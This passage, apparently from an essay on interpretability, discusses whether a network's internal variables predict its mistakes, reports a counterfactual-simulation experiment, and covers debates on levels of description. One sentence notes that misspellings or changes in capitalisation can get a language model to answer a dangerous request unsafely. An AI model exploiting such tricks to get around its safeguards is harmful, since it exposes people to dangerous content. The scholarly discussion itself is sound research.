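Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence in its answer, and with probes trained to predict directly whether an answer would be right. Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the best of four versions of the confidence measure.

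| Altered task | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe on last token of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Multiple choice with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Instruction in a reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

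Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On ordinary price questions, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, but when the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation's only to 0.86. The probe had evidently learned signs of a right answer that were reliable only for familiar prompts.

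The result depends on knowing how to read the model's answers. The 0.86 for prices comes from interpreting the answer as a whole, while scoring only its first few tokens gave 0.62. Counterfactual simulation also does worse when researchers know little about the mechanism. For multiple-choice questions, they could specify little beyond the format, and confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on ordinary prompts (0.81 against 0.79).

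Some states in early layers had high interchange-intervention accuracy but predicted the model's mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes those states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that, if two candidates for a variable have similar accuracy, researchers might prefer the one that better predicts mistakes.

Huang and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the variables a model uses predict its performance on new inputs better than features that merely correlate with success. It is weaker evidence for the particular algorithms, because they didn't test whether rival algorithms that fit the model equally well would have predicted the mistakes just as accurately. They also didn't retrain the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether such variables predict the effects of further learning.

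### When a network nearly follows an algorithm

Llama judged 91% of the altered price questions correctly. We could describe it as comparing the price with the two limits and sometimes making an error, or as following some messier procedure without error.

Geiger and colleagues describe a simpler case. A network matches the three-gate circuit for the pair task, except that one pair of different objects puts it into the state it normally has for matching objects, and it gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the two objects as the same, but this is true only if the three-gate circuit is the right description of the network. A second circuit, with the exception built in, fits the network perfectly. Strictly, the network runs this second circuit and does what that circuit requires, though its answer is still wrong for the task.

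Simplicity doesn't always favour the circuit without the exception. With ten shapes there are 100 ordered pairs, and "same, or a square followed by a diamond" is clearly a rule with an exception attached. With only two values, the exception can disappear into an ordinary gate:

| Third and fourth objects | XNOR | Network's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

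The last column is A₃ OR NOT A₄, which is about as simple as XNOR. Someone who saw only this column would have no reason to call it a faulty XNOR gate.

The case for the simpler algorithm is stronger when something corrects the lapses. Geiger and colleagues suggest that if a larger system treats the wrong answer as a mistake and training gradually removes it, the simple algorithm is an ideal that the network approaches. The simple algorithm then predicts the network's later behavior better than the exact account does. They add that a general habit of ascribing simple algorithms may lead to better predictions. An account that includes every observed lapse may also be recording noise, like a rule for the reversed dots in Dennett's picture.

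But lapses often follow a pattern. For instance, GPT-4 counted letters much more reliably when the correct answer was 30 than when it was 29, which is presumably a rarer number. Describing the model as "counting, with errors" leaves out how common the number is, which best predicts the errors. These may not even be failures of the procedure that training produced, since the model learned to predict text and common numbers are usually a better guess.

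In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) use symbolic systems such as logic and grammar at one level, to describe the problem a network has to solve, and the network's own processes at another, to explain how it approximates a solution. Those processes also have to explain behaviour that fits no neat rule. Misspellings or changes in capitalisation can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, and knowledge of the world interferes with judgments of logical validity in both people and language models. In this view, an answer can be wrong for the task and still be a normal product of the algorithm.

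A description should therefore include the lapses only if something predicts them. If they look random and shrink with training, the simple algorithm with some noise is the better description. If the wording of the prompt or the frequency of the answer predicts them, an account that ignores this leaves out part of how the network works.

### Do levels depend on the questions people ask?

Putnam thought the superiority of the geometrical explanation was "not a subjective matter". By Pylyshyn's criterion, too, a system either has a level or lacks it. Dennett's position is milder. He holds that a pattern can be in the data unnoticed, but that one observer may choose a simple pattern with a lot of noise and another a complicated pattern with less. If both predict about equally well, he leaves the choice to the observers and sees no further fact that would settle it.

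Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Depending on the researcher's settings, a sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or several narrower ones. Biologists similarly describe a neuron at more than one level. They treat its firing as one step in a larger mechanism, then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels, without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would choose a decomposition according to its purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

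Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of each view. They argue that a trained network's internal structure already contains an explanation of its behaviour, so researchers can be right or wrong about it. But the best explanation for a particular person also depends on the concepts they know and what they want to do. Someone certifying a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly.

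These views are easier to reconcile than they sound. To explain why the peg splintered, we need to know about the grain of the wood, but to explain why it got stuck, we need to know its diagonal. The question determines which facts are relevant, but not whether the peg fits the round hole.

Some levels of description are better than others, even though the choice depends on the question being asked. Vilas and colleagues criticize researchers for often picking a level arbitrarily, for instance because an earlier study used it. They describe a better example from research on speech. Scientists had long supposed that the brain must divide speech into segments, and they made progress on how it does so by studying the rhythms of groups of neurons instead of the wiring of individual circuits. That level was useful because it connected a proposed operation to something measurable in the brain.

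Realists and pluralists still disagree about whether a network has a privileged level of description independent of the questions people ask about it. A realist can point out that later layers respond in the same way to many different activations, much as a circuit treats slightly different voltages as the same digit, and that these groupings exist without an observer. A pluralist can reply that one later component may ignore differences that another responds to, so a single network can support several groupings. Experiments can show which differences a given component ignores, but they can't settle which component the explanation should be about.
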